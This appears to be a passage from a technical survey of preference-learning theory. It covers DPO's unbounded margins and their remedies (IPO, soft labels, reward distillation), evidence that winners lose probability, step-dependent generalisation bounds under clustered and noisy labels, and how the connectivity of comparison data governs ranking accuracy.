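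The coefficient $\beta$ is supposed to keep the policy near the reference. Let $u$ be the change in the log-odds of winner against loser since the start of training, so that the DPO margin is $\beta u$. The loss $\log(1+e^{-\beta u})$ reaches zero only as $u$ goes to infinity, whatever the value of $\beta$. What $\beta$ changes is the speed. If gradient descent acts directly on $u$ with a step size of 1, reaching $u=20$ takes about

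$$\frac{u}{\beta}+\frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta^2}$$

steps, which is 840 for $\beta=0.1$ and 485 million for $\beta=1$.

When labels disagree, $\beta$ does control the final distance. If three of a pair's four labels favour the same response, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 3$, which changes the odds by a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$. That factor is 3 for $\beta=1$ and 59,049 for $\beta=0.1$. Most pairs have only one label, though, so their loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

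Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the two-stage route is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits. Its reward margins stay finite, and the KL penalty in the second stage still has an effect. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give another reason why the penalty is weak. They show that the same DPO loss follows from a different objective, in which the sum defining the KL penalty runs only over the responses in the list. Suppose the best unlisted response has reward $r^\circ$, at least as high as any listed one. It faces no penalty, so it receives all the leftover probability, and each listed response $y$ ends up with

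$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-r^\circ)/\beta-1}.$$

Every listed response, winner or loser, falls to at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. The constant terms cancel in the margin, so the DPO loss does not rule this policy out.

### How well the assumptions fit a language model

The assumption about pairs is fairly realistic, since preference datasets rarely repeat a response, but margins can diverge without it. For example, when A is ranked over B and B over C, B both wins and loses a comparison, yet the loss still goes to zero as the scores move apart in that order.

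Assuming a free parameter per response is much less realistic, because a language model uses the same weights for every response. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the effect in a small test.

One gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the winner, lowered that of the loser and left unrelated responses almost unchanged. It also raised the probability of paraphrases of the winner, which no judge had compared. At this stage, because all responses share the same weights, training moves probability to unseen responses that are probably good.

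Unseen responses hold almost all of a language model's probability even before training, because any one long response is so unlikely. It is therefore not evidence of a problem that they still hold almost all of it afterwards. It matters which unseen responses gain probability, but we can learn little about that from the loss on the listed pairs.

Fisch and colleagues study a bag-of-words model with shared weights, which draws each word independently from one distribution. Suppose there are 100 words, all equally likely before training, and each response has ten words. The winner and loser share nine distinct words, and the remaining word is "yes" in the winner and "no" in the loser. Training raises the score of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount and leaves the other 98 scores unchanged.

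| Score of "yes" | Winner's probability, relative to the start | Probability of "yes" ten times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $10^{-20}$ |
| 2.4 | 4.6 | $10^{-10}$ |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 10 | about $10^{-19}$ | 0.96 |

The winner's probability rises at first, but "yes" eventually becomes so common that the winner's other nine words rarely appear. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO margin in the last row is only 2 and the loss is 0.127, so the collapse comes long before the loss is fully minimised. Fisch and colleagues prove that the decline is faster when winner and loser are similar. Stopping early enough to protect such pairs may leave the model undertrained on pairs that differ more. A real language model uses context, so it wouldn't collapse in quite this way.

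### Clipping and finite targets

The simplest remedy is to clip the scores. If C wins its only comparison in the three-response example and scores are limited to between −1 and 1, the best fit gives A, B and C scores of about 0, −1 and 1. Clipping bounds the population loss, but C still ranks first.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues change the loss itself. Their method, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

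$$\Big(u-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

The log-odds now have a finite target, and exceeding it raises the loss. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and a unanimous preference, the preferred response ends up with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$, which is 0.62 for $\beta=1$ and 0.993 for $\beta=0.1$. DPO would drive this probability to 1 for both values of $\beta$.

The IPO paper compares DPO and IPO on three responses, with one comparison for each pair, all consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, repeated with ten random seeds, DPO had put all the probability on the top response for every $\beta$ tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference when $\beta$ was large. Its exact solution for $\beta=1$ gives the three responses probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. The paper has no experiment on a language model.

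IPO also has weaknesses. It sets the same target gap for a pair with one label as for a pair with 100 unanimous labels, so in the example of Zhu and colleagues, the margin by which it places C above A is more than twice the margin by which it places A above B. Extra evidence can also shrink the gaps in a correct ranking. Fisch and colleagues point out that if the list holds only the neighbouring pairs of a ten-response ranking, IPO separates the top and bottom responses by nine times the target gap. Adding the other 36 pairs, all consistent with the ranking, reduces this to 1.8 times the target gap.

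A finite target doesn't determine the probabilities of unseen responses either. If the list compares only two of three responses, IPO fixes the ratio of those two responses' probabilities, and a policy that gives the third a probability of 99% can still have the lowest loss. In the bag-of-words model with $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target is a score of 2.5 for "yes", where the winner's probability is near its peak. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the target to 5, where the winner has lost 98% of its initial probability.

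### Soft labels

Zhu and colleagues keep the logistic loss but change the labels as training proceeds, a method they call iterative data smoothing. Each label $a$ starts at 1 or 0, and after each epoch (a pass through the data) it moves towards the model's own prediction:

$$a\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')\big).$$

With $\lambda=0.7$, the value used in the language-model experiments, a label of 1 on a pair for which the model predicts 0.6 becomes 0.72. The method relies on frequent pairs moving the scores before their labels change much, while the label of a rare pair drifts to one half before its scores move far. In the ideal case, the model learns the true difference between A and B and leaves C's score equal to A's.

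The next table compares the optimal policies for the example when C wins its only comparison, $\beta=1$ and the reference policy is uniform. Each policy's share of A is also its average true reward.

| Fitting method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| True scores | 58% | 21% | 21% |
| Logistic loss, fully minimised | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Scores clipped at 1 | 24% | 9% | 67% |
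| IPO | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Soft labels, ideal case | 42% | 16% | 42% |

Clipping and IPO limit the damage, but both policies are still worse than the untrained one. Only soft labels improve on it.

In their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on a dataset of helpful and harmless answers. A 6-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and served as the true reward. With ordinary training, the test loss began to rise after one or two epochs, while with soft labels it kept falling until it levelled off. They then used PPO to train a 125-million-parameter policy. Its true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model, but kept growing under the one trained with soft labels. On a summarisation dataset, ordinary training lost little test accuracy, yet the policies trained under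 the two kinds of reward model differed clearly.

The method fails if it runs for too long. Zhu and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, its only stationary point gives every response the same score. Developers therefore have to stop before the method fails. In their experiments, Zhu and colleagues restored the best checkpoint after each epoch. A second version has a stationary point at the true scores, but it performed worse in preliminary tests and overfitted.

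### Distillation from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues go back to an explicit reward model and train the policy to copy its margins. For any two responses, their distillation loss is

$$\big(\hat r(x,y)-\hat r(x,y')-\beta u\big)^2,$$

where $u$ is now the change in the log-odds of $y$ against $y'$. The target is finite because the reward model's outputs are, and it can vary from pair to pair, unlike IPO's. The loss needs no labels, so developers could also apply it to new responses. If the pairs cover every possible response, minimising it gives the optimal policy for that reward model.

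The main test of distillation used summaries of Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the source of true preferences. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. When that share was half or less, distillation scored significantly higher on the true reward than DPO or IPO. On a dataset without an artificial bias, the gain was small. The distilled policy won 65.6% of comparisons with the starting model, against 64.2% for the DPO policy, and the distilled and DPO policies tied when compared directly.

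Distillation also copies the reward model's mistakes. A version with five reward models did better when short summaries usually won, but its designers had deliberately given the five different length biases. Using different checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. Pessimistic ensembles can also work without reward models, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

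In *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024) object that the five-model version has to be constructed carefully. They distil from a single reward model and add a term that learns directly from the labels. Their model, trained on Reddit and tested on news articles, wrote summaries that GPT-4o preferred to those of the five-model version in about 79% of comparisons and to DPO's in about 80%. The advantage seems smaller when each method is compared with human-written summaries, which won 52.8% of the time against their method, 54.4% against the five-model version and 58.5% against DPO.

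### Limiting the gain from suppressing losers

In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) apply a kind of clipping to the loser alone, replacing its probability in the loss with an average of its current and reference probabilities. Driving the loser's probability to zero halves this average, which adds at most $\log 2$ to the log-odds, so any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising the winner's probability. If every step lowers the loss, the winner keeps at least half its reference probability.

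On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, the change raised the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 25.3 with DPO to 27.2, and that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 72.7 to 74.3. Each figure comes from a single run on 541 prompts, so part of the gain may be noise. Fully minimising the new loss on one pair would still put all the probability on the winner. This stops probability from moving to unseen responses, but it doesn't keep the policy near the reference.

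Pipano and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a different measure of distance. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, divides the coefficient $\beta$ for each response by the ratio of the response's current probability to its reference probability. With $\beta=0.01$ and the winner's probability unchanged, a margin of 2 requires the loser to fall to about 2% of its reference probability. Under DPO, the loser would have to fall by a factor of $e^{200}$. The SquaredPO loss still has no finite minimum, but it becomes small before the policy has moved far.

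### Evidence from trained language models

Several recent experiments confirm that winners lose probability under DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports it for a 410-million-parameter model.

In that model, probability also concentrated on outputs that were already likely. The pattern in *Gradient-Gated DPO* fits a theorem in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) that a single DPO update can move probability to responses outside the pair, especially those with a high initial probability. The theorem does not require these responses to be paraphrases of the winner, as the ones that gained probability were in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*.

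Cho and colleagues came close to full minimisation by training the small Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of the UltraFeedback dataset. The probabilities of both the winning and losing responses fell under DPO.

Pipano and colleagues measured the effect on quality in a larger model by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for up to four epochs with $\beta=0.01$. GPT-4 compared the trained model's summaries of 512 posts with those of the model before this training. The table includes χPO, an earlier method that also changes the distance measure.

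| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the winners whose probability fell in the first epoch kept falling in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. Stopping DPO after one epoch avoided the damage without extra computation, and DPO then scored about as well as SquaredPO on two general benchmarks. SquaredPO mainly prevented harm, since its policy was never much better than the starting model. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with a method that trains only a small set of added weights. Such a low $\beta$ also makes large shifts more likely.

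Winners' probabilities also fall in large models. Pipano and colleagues list Nvidia's technical report on Nemotron-4 340B, a model with 340 billion parameters, among the works that document this. According to Cho and colleagues, the model's developers added a supervised loss on the winners to counter the fall. A drawback is that, at common settings, the added term pushes the winner's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term does. In the 100-epoch test, it drove that probability towards 1.

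A fall in the winning response's probability does not always mean a worse policy, as the first epoch of the Llama experiment shows. The risk of a worse policy is greater for tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO reduced performance in mathematics and reasoning. It also cites studies that attribute the problem to pairs with similar winners and losers, as the bag-of-words model would predict, although those studies measured similarity in different ways.

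## The gap after a limited number of training steps

Developers usually stop training well before the loss reaches its minimum, often after one or two passes through the data. A bound for the exact minimiser may be of little use to them. Suppose each pair on the list has one label and some model in the class could fit every label, so the lowest possible empirical loss is zero. A briefly trained model that gives every recorded winner a margin of 0.03 ranks all the training triples correctly, but its loss is still 0.678. Extending the minimiser's bound to this model means adding 0.678 as an optimisation error, and an excess risk of that size is compatible with any shortfall in accuracy. The uniform bound on the gap also applies to the briefly trained model, but only because it applies to every model in the class.

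Im and Li (2024), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, derive bounds that depend on the number of steps by following the reward margin of each triple during DPO training, whereas algorithmic stability derives such bounds from the effect of replacing one triple. They define population risk as the probability that a new triple has a margin of zero or less, which is one minus the preference accuracy if ties count as errors. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all margins are zero and the risk is 1.

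### How one triple moves another's margin

The theory assumes that each response is a single token and that training changes only the output matrix $W$, which turns the network's final vector into a score for each token. The rest of the network, which turns a prompt $x$ into the vector $\psi(x)$, stays frozen. Write $e_{w,j}$ and $e_{l,j}$ for the vectors that have a 1 in the position of the winning or losing token and 0 elsewhere. The DPO margin of triple $j$ is then linear in the change to $W$:

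$$m_j=\beta\,(e_{w,j}-e_{l,j})^\top(W-W_0)\,\psi(x_j).$$

Im and Li treat gradient descent as a continuous process. If we measure time in units that absorb the learning rate, the margin grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm_j}{dt}=\frac{\beta^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma(-m_i)\,A_{ij}\,\psi(x_i)^\top\psi(x_j),\qquad A_{ij}=(e_{w,j}-e_{l,j})^\top(e_{w,i}-e_{l,i}).$$

The factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the wrong outcome on triple $i$, so a triple has less influence once the model has learned it. $A_{ij}$ is 2 if the two triples have the same winner and loser, −2 if these are reversed, and 0 if the triples share no token. The last factor measures how similar the network's representations of the two prompts are. Training on a triple therefore raises the margins of triples with similar prompts and the same winner. It also raises the margins of triples whose prompt representations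 point in the opposite direction and whose winner and loser are reversed.

The same equation describes a triple outside the training data. If its prompt resembles the training prompts with the same answer, its margin grows along with theirs. This argument does not use a measure of the model class's complexity.

For longer responses, Im and Li derive a similar equation token by token, with extra terms for the probabilities the model gives to other tokens. They do not prove a guarantee for that case.

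### A population made of clusters

Im and Li get a bound from the equation by assuming a particular population. Their motivating example is a set of persona datasets from Anthropic, in which the prompt contains the question "Is the following statement something you would say?" For the persona "risk-averse", the model should accept a statement about playing it safe and reject one about enjoying large risks.

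The population has $K$ such values, each with two clusters of prompts, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that go against it. The cluster centres are $b+c_k$ and $b-c_k$. The vector $b$ is common to all prompts and has length between 1/4 and 1/2, and the unit vectors $c_k$ are orthogonal to each other and to $b$. Prompts scatter around their centre with standard deviation $v$ in each of $d$ dimensions. All prompts in a cluster have the same winner and loser, and the opposite cluster reverses them. The list has $Q$ triples from each cluster, so it has $n=2KQ$ triples in total.

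At the start, each triple in the same cluster contributes about $2(1+\|b\|^2)$ to the sum, and each triple in the opposite cluster about $2(1-\|b\|^2)$. The shared part cancels, and since $\sigma(0)=1/2$, every margin grows at a rate of about $\beta^2/K$. Doubling the number of values halves the rate, because each value then has half the weight in the average loss.

By the first theorem, with high probability, every training margin stays between $\beta^2t/(8K)$ and $5\beta^2t/K$ until $t = K\log 3/(5\beta^2)$. At that point all the margins lie between 0.027 and 1.099, so the training error is zero, although the loss on a triple may have fallen only from 0.693 to 0.680. A margin of at most $\log 3$ means that training has raised the odds of the winner over the loser by at most a factor of $3^{1/\beta}$. If the reference policy favoured the loser by more than that factor, the trained policy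 still favours the loser.

The second theorem bounds the population risk at the same moment:

$$\Pr(m\le0)\le 2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}.$$

The proof uses the fact that $\sigma(-m_i)$ is still between 1/4 and 1/2 for every training triple, so they all still contribute to the sum. The margin of a new triple can then fail to grow only if the vector for its prompt lies unusually far from its cluster centre.

### How many samples each value needs

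We can solve the bound for the smallest $Q$ that brings it down to 5%.

| Number of values | Triples per cluster | Total triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 1,528 |
| 10 | 880 | 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | 2.2 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 triples per cluster. This is the scaling law in the paper's subtitle, in which the samples per value grow as $\log K$. Im and Li write that ten values require more than 875 samples per value, but $Q$ counts the samples in one cluster, so the figure per value is twice that. The theorem also shows only that this many samples are enough under its assumptions. Showing that they are required would take a lower bound.

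The law is at least as much about how tightly prompts must cluster as about how much data to collect. The theorem assumes that $v$ is at most $1/(32\sqrt Q)$, so a larger $Q$ requires tighter clusters, and this tightening produces the factor $e^{-Q/45}$. A more detailed version in the appendix keeps $v$ separate. If we hold $v$ fixed there and increase $Q$, the bound gets worse in proportion to $Q^2$. More samples help mainly by satisfying another condition, that $d$ is at most $5Q$. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, such as Llama-3.1-8B, this means at least 820 triples per cluster.

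The guarantee can also fail. For ten values, the main theorem's upper bound on the probability of failure falls below 1 only when $Q$ exceeds about 160,000. In the appendix version, a $Q$ of a few thousand is enough, unless an unspecified constant is very small.

In this model, "diverse values" means that each value has its own prompts and everyone agrees on the right answer to each prompt. The scaling law therefore applies to learning many separate topics, but not to learning from people who disagree about the same topic.

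### Experiments on personas

Im and Li fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with DPO on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 randomly chosen personas, using 90% of the statements for training and the rest for testing. They trained either the last layer alone or the whole network. In both cases, margins grew more slowly with more personas, and test margins behaved much like training margins. They also fully fine-tuned two other models on up to eight personas.

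| Personas | Mistral-7B test error | Mistral-7B training margin | Qwen3-8B test error | Qwen3-8B training margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 1.99 | 0.0% | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.8% | 1.87 | 2.7% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.85 | 9.8% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 5.6% | 1.73 | 18.3% | 0.23 |

The bound is proportional to $K$, and Im and Li report that a straight line fits test error against $K$ well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for Mistral, 0.97 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen. But four points are too few to establish that the relationship is linear. Fitting the Mistral errors against $\log K$ instead gives an $R^2$ of 0.96, slightly better than the fit against $K$, while for Qwen the fit against $K$ is better.

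These results are consistent with the theory but hardly test it. The experiments vary $K$ but not $Q$, so they don't show how many samples each value needs. With about 450 training statements per cluster, the bound on the error is 18 for a single persona, while the measured error was zero. Each setting also used a different random draw of personas, so some of the increase in error may come from harder personas. Almost any method that averages a loss over more topics would also learn each topic more slowly.

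The initial growth rate also predicts the size of the slowdown. If all runs had the same number of steps, the margin for eight personas would be one eighth of the margin for one. If they had the same number of epochs, the two margins would be equal, because the number of steps would grow with $K$. The measured ratios are 0.87 for Mistral and 0.36 for Qwen. Neither prediction applies exactly, because full fine-tuning changes $\psi$ and AdamW rescales the gradients.

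Im and Li also checked the assumptions about clusters. After they subtracted the shared component, embeddings of different personas were nearly at right angles, as the model requires. But the embeddings within each persona were more scattered than the theorem allows. With embeddings scaled to length 1, the average squared distance from a persona's centre was 0.227, more than 40 times the theorem's limit.

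### Flipped labels and uncertain labels

So far every label has been correct. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, consider two kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the pair, as when an annotator clicks the wrong button. Let $P^{\mathrm{swap}}(x,y,y')=P(x,y',y)$ be the population with every winner and loser exchanged. The noisy population is a mixture of the two:

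$$P_\varepsilon=(1-\varepsilon)\,P+\varepsilon\,P^{\mathrm{swap}},\qquad \eta_\varepsilon-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\big(\eta-\tfrac12\big).$$

Flipping labels leaves the comparison distribution unchanged and moves every preference probability towards one half. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.74. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the same response in each pair remains more likely to be preferred.

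In the second kind, the annotator is uncertain, and the chance of an error depends on how close the two responses are in true reward. If $\Delta$ is the first response's true reward minus the second's, the annotator prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\Delta/\omega)$, where a larger $\omega$ means more uncertainty. This is also a mixture of right and swapped labels, but the weight on the swapped labels varies with $\Delta$. With $\omega=2$, a pair that differs by 4 is mislabelled 12% of the time, and a pair that differs by 0.2 is mislabelled 47.5% of the time.

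Uncertainty divides all the scores by $\omega$, so the Bradley-Terry model still holds, but it generally does not hold under random flips. Suppose A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 2 each, so A beats C with log-odds of 4. With 10% flips, these become 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05, and no scores can fit all three. A Bradley-Terry model trained on flipped labels therefore keeps some error in its predicted probabilities even with unlimited data, although the flips don't change which option in each pair is preferred more often.

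Flipped labels also distort accuracy measured on held-out data. If each label is flipped with probability $\varepsilon$, a model with accuracy $a$ on the correct labels scores $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)a$ on the noisy ones. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, are noisy. If exactly 25% were flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of 95% would score 72.5%.

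### How the guarantee depends on noise and sample size

The second paper again trains only the output matrix, but with a single value whose two clusters lie on the surface of a sphere. The parameter $\gamma$ measures how concentrated the clusters are. The result covers DPO, IPO and SLiC, a method that uses a hinge loss, because changing the loss changes only the factor $\sigma(-m_i)$ in the margin equation. If training is short enough and

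$$\varepsilon\le\frac12-C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}},$$

then with high probability the risk on clean labels is at most a constant times $e^{-d\gamma^2/(5(2+\gamma))}$. The factor $C$ depends on the angle between the clusters and on the length of training. For uncertain labels, the result is the same apart from a small correction that shrinks as $1/d$.

The noise rate $\varepsilon$ determines whether the guarantee applies, but below the threshold it does not affect the bound on the risk. The threshold approaches one half as the list grows. Early training moves $W$ in the direction of an average of the prompt vectors, each with a sign given by its label. Label flips multiply the useful part of this average by $1-2\varepsilon$, while its sampling error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring logarithms, the required $n$ therefore grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Flipping 25% of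 the labels requires 4 times as much data as clean labels, and flipping 45% requires 100 times as much.

The exact conditions are much harder to meet than the formula suggests. One requires the clusters to be at least 157 degrees apart, and another allows an angle that wide only if $n$ exceeds $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. One step in the proof also seems wrong, because it limits the average sideways scatter of $n/2$ prompts to $4/n$, but such averages normally shrink only as $1/\sqrt n$. Correcting this would probably change the constants but not the scaling with $1-2\varepsilon$.

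Simulations with 512 dimensions and 200 to 2,000 samples per cluster nevertheless showed the expected pattern, with noise reducing accuracy less when the clusters were tighter or had more samples.

In the main test on a language model, Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on two personas, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs per setting. The model stayed accurate up to a higher noise rate on "willingness to make acausal trades" (deals with agents it can't communicate with) than on "desire to remove safety precautions". The centres of the two clusters were 18.3 apart for the first persona and 5.1 for the second. Across three Llama models, those with more widely separated clusters were also more robust, but the models also differed in size and instruction tuning. The average embedding had length 140, so if all these measurements use the same scale, the clusters were only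 about 8 degrees apart for the first persona and 2 for the second. The experiments support the idea that separation matters, but their conditions were very far from those of the theorem.

In all the experiments, accuracy fell in a nearly straight line to 50% as the flip rate approached one half. Im and Li prove that this should happen for any sample size. Flipping every label reverses every margin, so the expected risk at rate $\varepsilon$ is one minus the risk at $1-\varepsilon$. The risk curve therefore passes through one half at $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and has no curvature there. Any method that treats the two labels symmetrically would show this, so the agreement between experiment and proof is weak evidence for the rest of the theory.

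### Errors that more labels do not remove

Im and Li remark that their theorem should also apply when each triple has its own flip probability, with $\varepsilon$ set to the average. That may be true for two nearly opposite clusters, but in general it matters which pairs have the errors.

Suppose the longer response is worse in 30% of pairs, and judges choose it in 70% of their comparisons of those pairs but are always right on the rest. Their average error rate is 21%. If the same number of errors were spread at random over all pairs, judges would still choose the better response most of the time on every pair, and a flexible enough model could learn to rank all of them correctly. With the length bias, judges usually choose the worse response in 30% of pairs. A model that learns this population perfectly has a true accuracy of 70%, and more labels make it more confident in the wrong rankings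 without correcting them.

Testing on held-out data from the same judges would not reveal the problem. The biased model would score 91% on their labels, while the model trained on randomly flipped labels would score 79% despite ranking every pair correctly. Losses designed to be robust to a range of label distributions can help only if that range includes the correct distribution.

Some apparent noise is real disagreement between users. When triples don't record the judge, this disagreement looks the same as random flips. If 30% of users want the opposite of what the others want on every pair, the model learns the majority's choice, as it would if 30% of labels were flipped at random, but that choice is always wrong for the minority. Shirali (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found that full feedback from each type of user allows the optimal policy to be learned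 consistently, but that no DPO-style direct loss can do so efficiently.

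## Accuracy on pairs the data rarely compares

A model can be badly wrong about a rarely compared pair and still have a low population risk, as the example with one wrong label in 1,001 showed. This can happen even when every label is right.

Scores carry information from one pair to another. A model that has learned the margins of A over B and of B over C also has a margin for A over C, which is their sum. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, this margin is right whenever the other two are. But errors in the margins also add up. If the data compare ten responses in a chain, each only with the next, and the fitted scores overstate every neighbouring margin by 0.2, they overstate the margin between the first response and the last by 1.8.

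### Connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues define a quantity, connectivity, that limits how far such errors can grow. Let $Q$ be the test distribution of prompts and responses, $f$ and $g$ any two models in the class, and $\Delta_f$ the margin that $f$ gives a pair. Then

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb E_{\widetilde P}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim Q(\cdot\mid x)}\big[f(x,y)-g(x,y)\big]}.$$

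The numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' margins on the compared pairs. The denominator measures how much their scores differ on test responses, ignoring any constant shift within a prompt. If $\lambda$ is small, two models can nearly match on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test distribution. Enlarging the model class can lower $\lambda$ but never raise it, because the infimum is then taken over more pairs of models.

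Suppose a prompt has four responses, A, B, C and D, whose scores can be set independently, and the test distribution is uniform. In a chain, the data compare only A with B, B with C, and C with D, equally often. If two models' scores differ by 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 on the four responses, their margins differ by 1 on every compared pair. The mean squared margin difference is then 1 and the variance of the score differences is 1.25, so the ratio is 0.8, close to the minimum of 0.78 over all pairs of models. If the data instead compare all six pairs of responses equally often, the mean squared margin difference rises to 3.33 and the ratio to 2.67, and any other two models would give the same ratio.

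In this setting, connectivity is $m$ times the Fiedler value of the comparison graph, where $m$ is the number of responses. The graph has a node for each response and an edge for each compared pair, weighted by how often the pair appears in the data. The Fiedler value is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, and it is low when the graph is easy to cut into two large parts.

| Responses | Chain | One response against each of the others | All pairs |
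|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2.22 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 1.01 | 2.02 |

The two middle designs, the chain and the comparison of everything with one common response, use the same number of different pairs. But with 100 responses, using a common response gives about 1,000 times the connectivity of the chain, because no two responses are more than two comparisons apart. If the responses fall into two groups that are never compared with each other, connectivity is zero, and raising every score in one group by the same amount would not change the margin of any compared pair.

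For a linear reward model, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. The matrix describes how the features of the two responses differ in the compared pairs, rescaled by how much the features vary in the test distribution. Suppose the two responses in a training pair often differ a lot in length but hardly ever in whether they cite sources. If citations vary widely in the test distribution, connectivity is low, because the data barely constrain the weight on citations. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) makes a related assumption for methods like DPO. The coverage coefficient applies the same idea to a trained policy.

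### From connectivity to accuracy

Assume that Bradley-Terry holds with true score $r^*$ and that the class contains $r^*$. For two independent test responses, the mean squared error of the margin is twice the variance in the denominator, so it is at most $2/\lambda$ times the mean squared error on the compared pairs. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the second derivative of the logistic loss is at least $c_B=\sigma(2B)(1-\sigma(2B))$. The error on the compared pairs is therefore at most $2/c_B$ times the excess risk. Together these steps give

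$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big]\le\frac{4}{c_B\,\lambda}\big(\mathcal L_P(\hat r)-\mathcal L^*\big).$$

The estimation theorem of Pukdee and colleagues adds a bound on the excess risk. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big]\lesssim\frac{1}{c_B\,\lambda}\left(\mathfrak R_n+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{n}}\right),$$

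where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the margins and $M$ the largest possible loss. If the class does not contain $r^*$, extra terms appear, and one of them is also divided by $\lambda$. Low connectivity can therefore magnify approximation error as well as sampling error.

With $B=1$ and an excess risk of 0.02, the mean squared error for ten responses is at most 0.34 when the data compare all pairs and at most 7.0 when they compare only the pairs in the chain. To get the same guarantee from the chain, the excess risk would have to be 20 times lower. The bound on the excess risk falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so this would take about 400 times as many triples.

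To turn this into accuracy, note that a model can rank a pair wrongly only if the error in its margin is at least as large as the true margin. By Markov's inequality, the share of pairs with an error of $k$ or more is at most the mean squared error divided by $k^2$. Hence, for every $k>0$,

$$\mathrm{Acc}_Q(\hat r)\ge\Pr_Q\big(|\Delta_{r^*}|\ge k\big)-\frac{1}{k^2}\,\mathbb E_Q\big[(\Delta_{\hat r}-\Delta_{r^*})^2\big].$$

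Substituting the estimation bound for the last term of this inequality gives the accuracy theorem, where accuracy means agreement with the true ranking rather than with noisy labels. If 90% of test pairs have a true margin of at least 1, the theorem guarantees at least 56% accuracy for the fully compared set but gives no guarantee for the chain.

### Why margin and connectivity pull apart

Larger true margins and higher connectivity both improve the guarantee, but increasing one often lowers the other. Suppose developers keep the distribution of losers fixed and concentrate the winners more strongly on the best responses. The margins grow, but the data contain fewer comparisons among the other responses.

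Pukdee and colleagues tested this in their simulation with 16 items. They drew losers with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha r^*}$ and adjusted the winners to keep the target score the same. Estimated connectivity peaked at 3.97 for $\alpha=-0.5$, which slightly favours low-scoring losers, and fell to 0.006 for $\alpha=16$, where nearly all the losers were high-scoring. Low connectivity reliably came with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. We should expect this from a worst-case measure, since the two models that are hardest to tell apart may have little to do with the true score.

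They also optimised the loser distribution for connectivity while multiplying the target score by different constants. Connectivity rose in every case, but accuracy improved only when the constant was large. With a small constant, the margins were too narrow for the extra connectivity to help.

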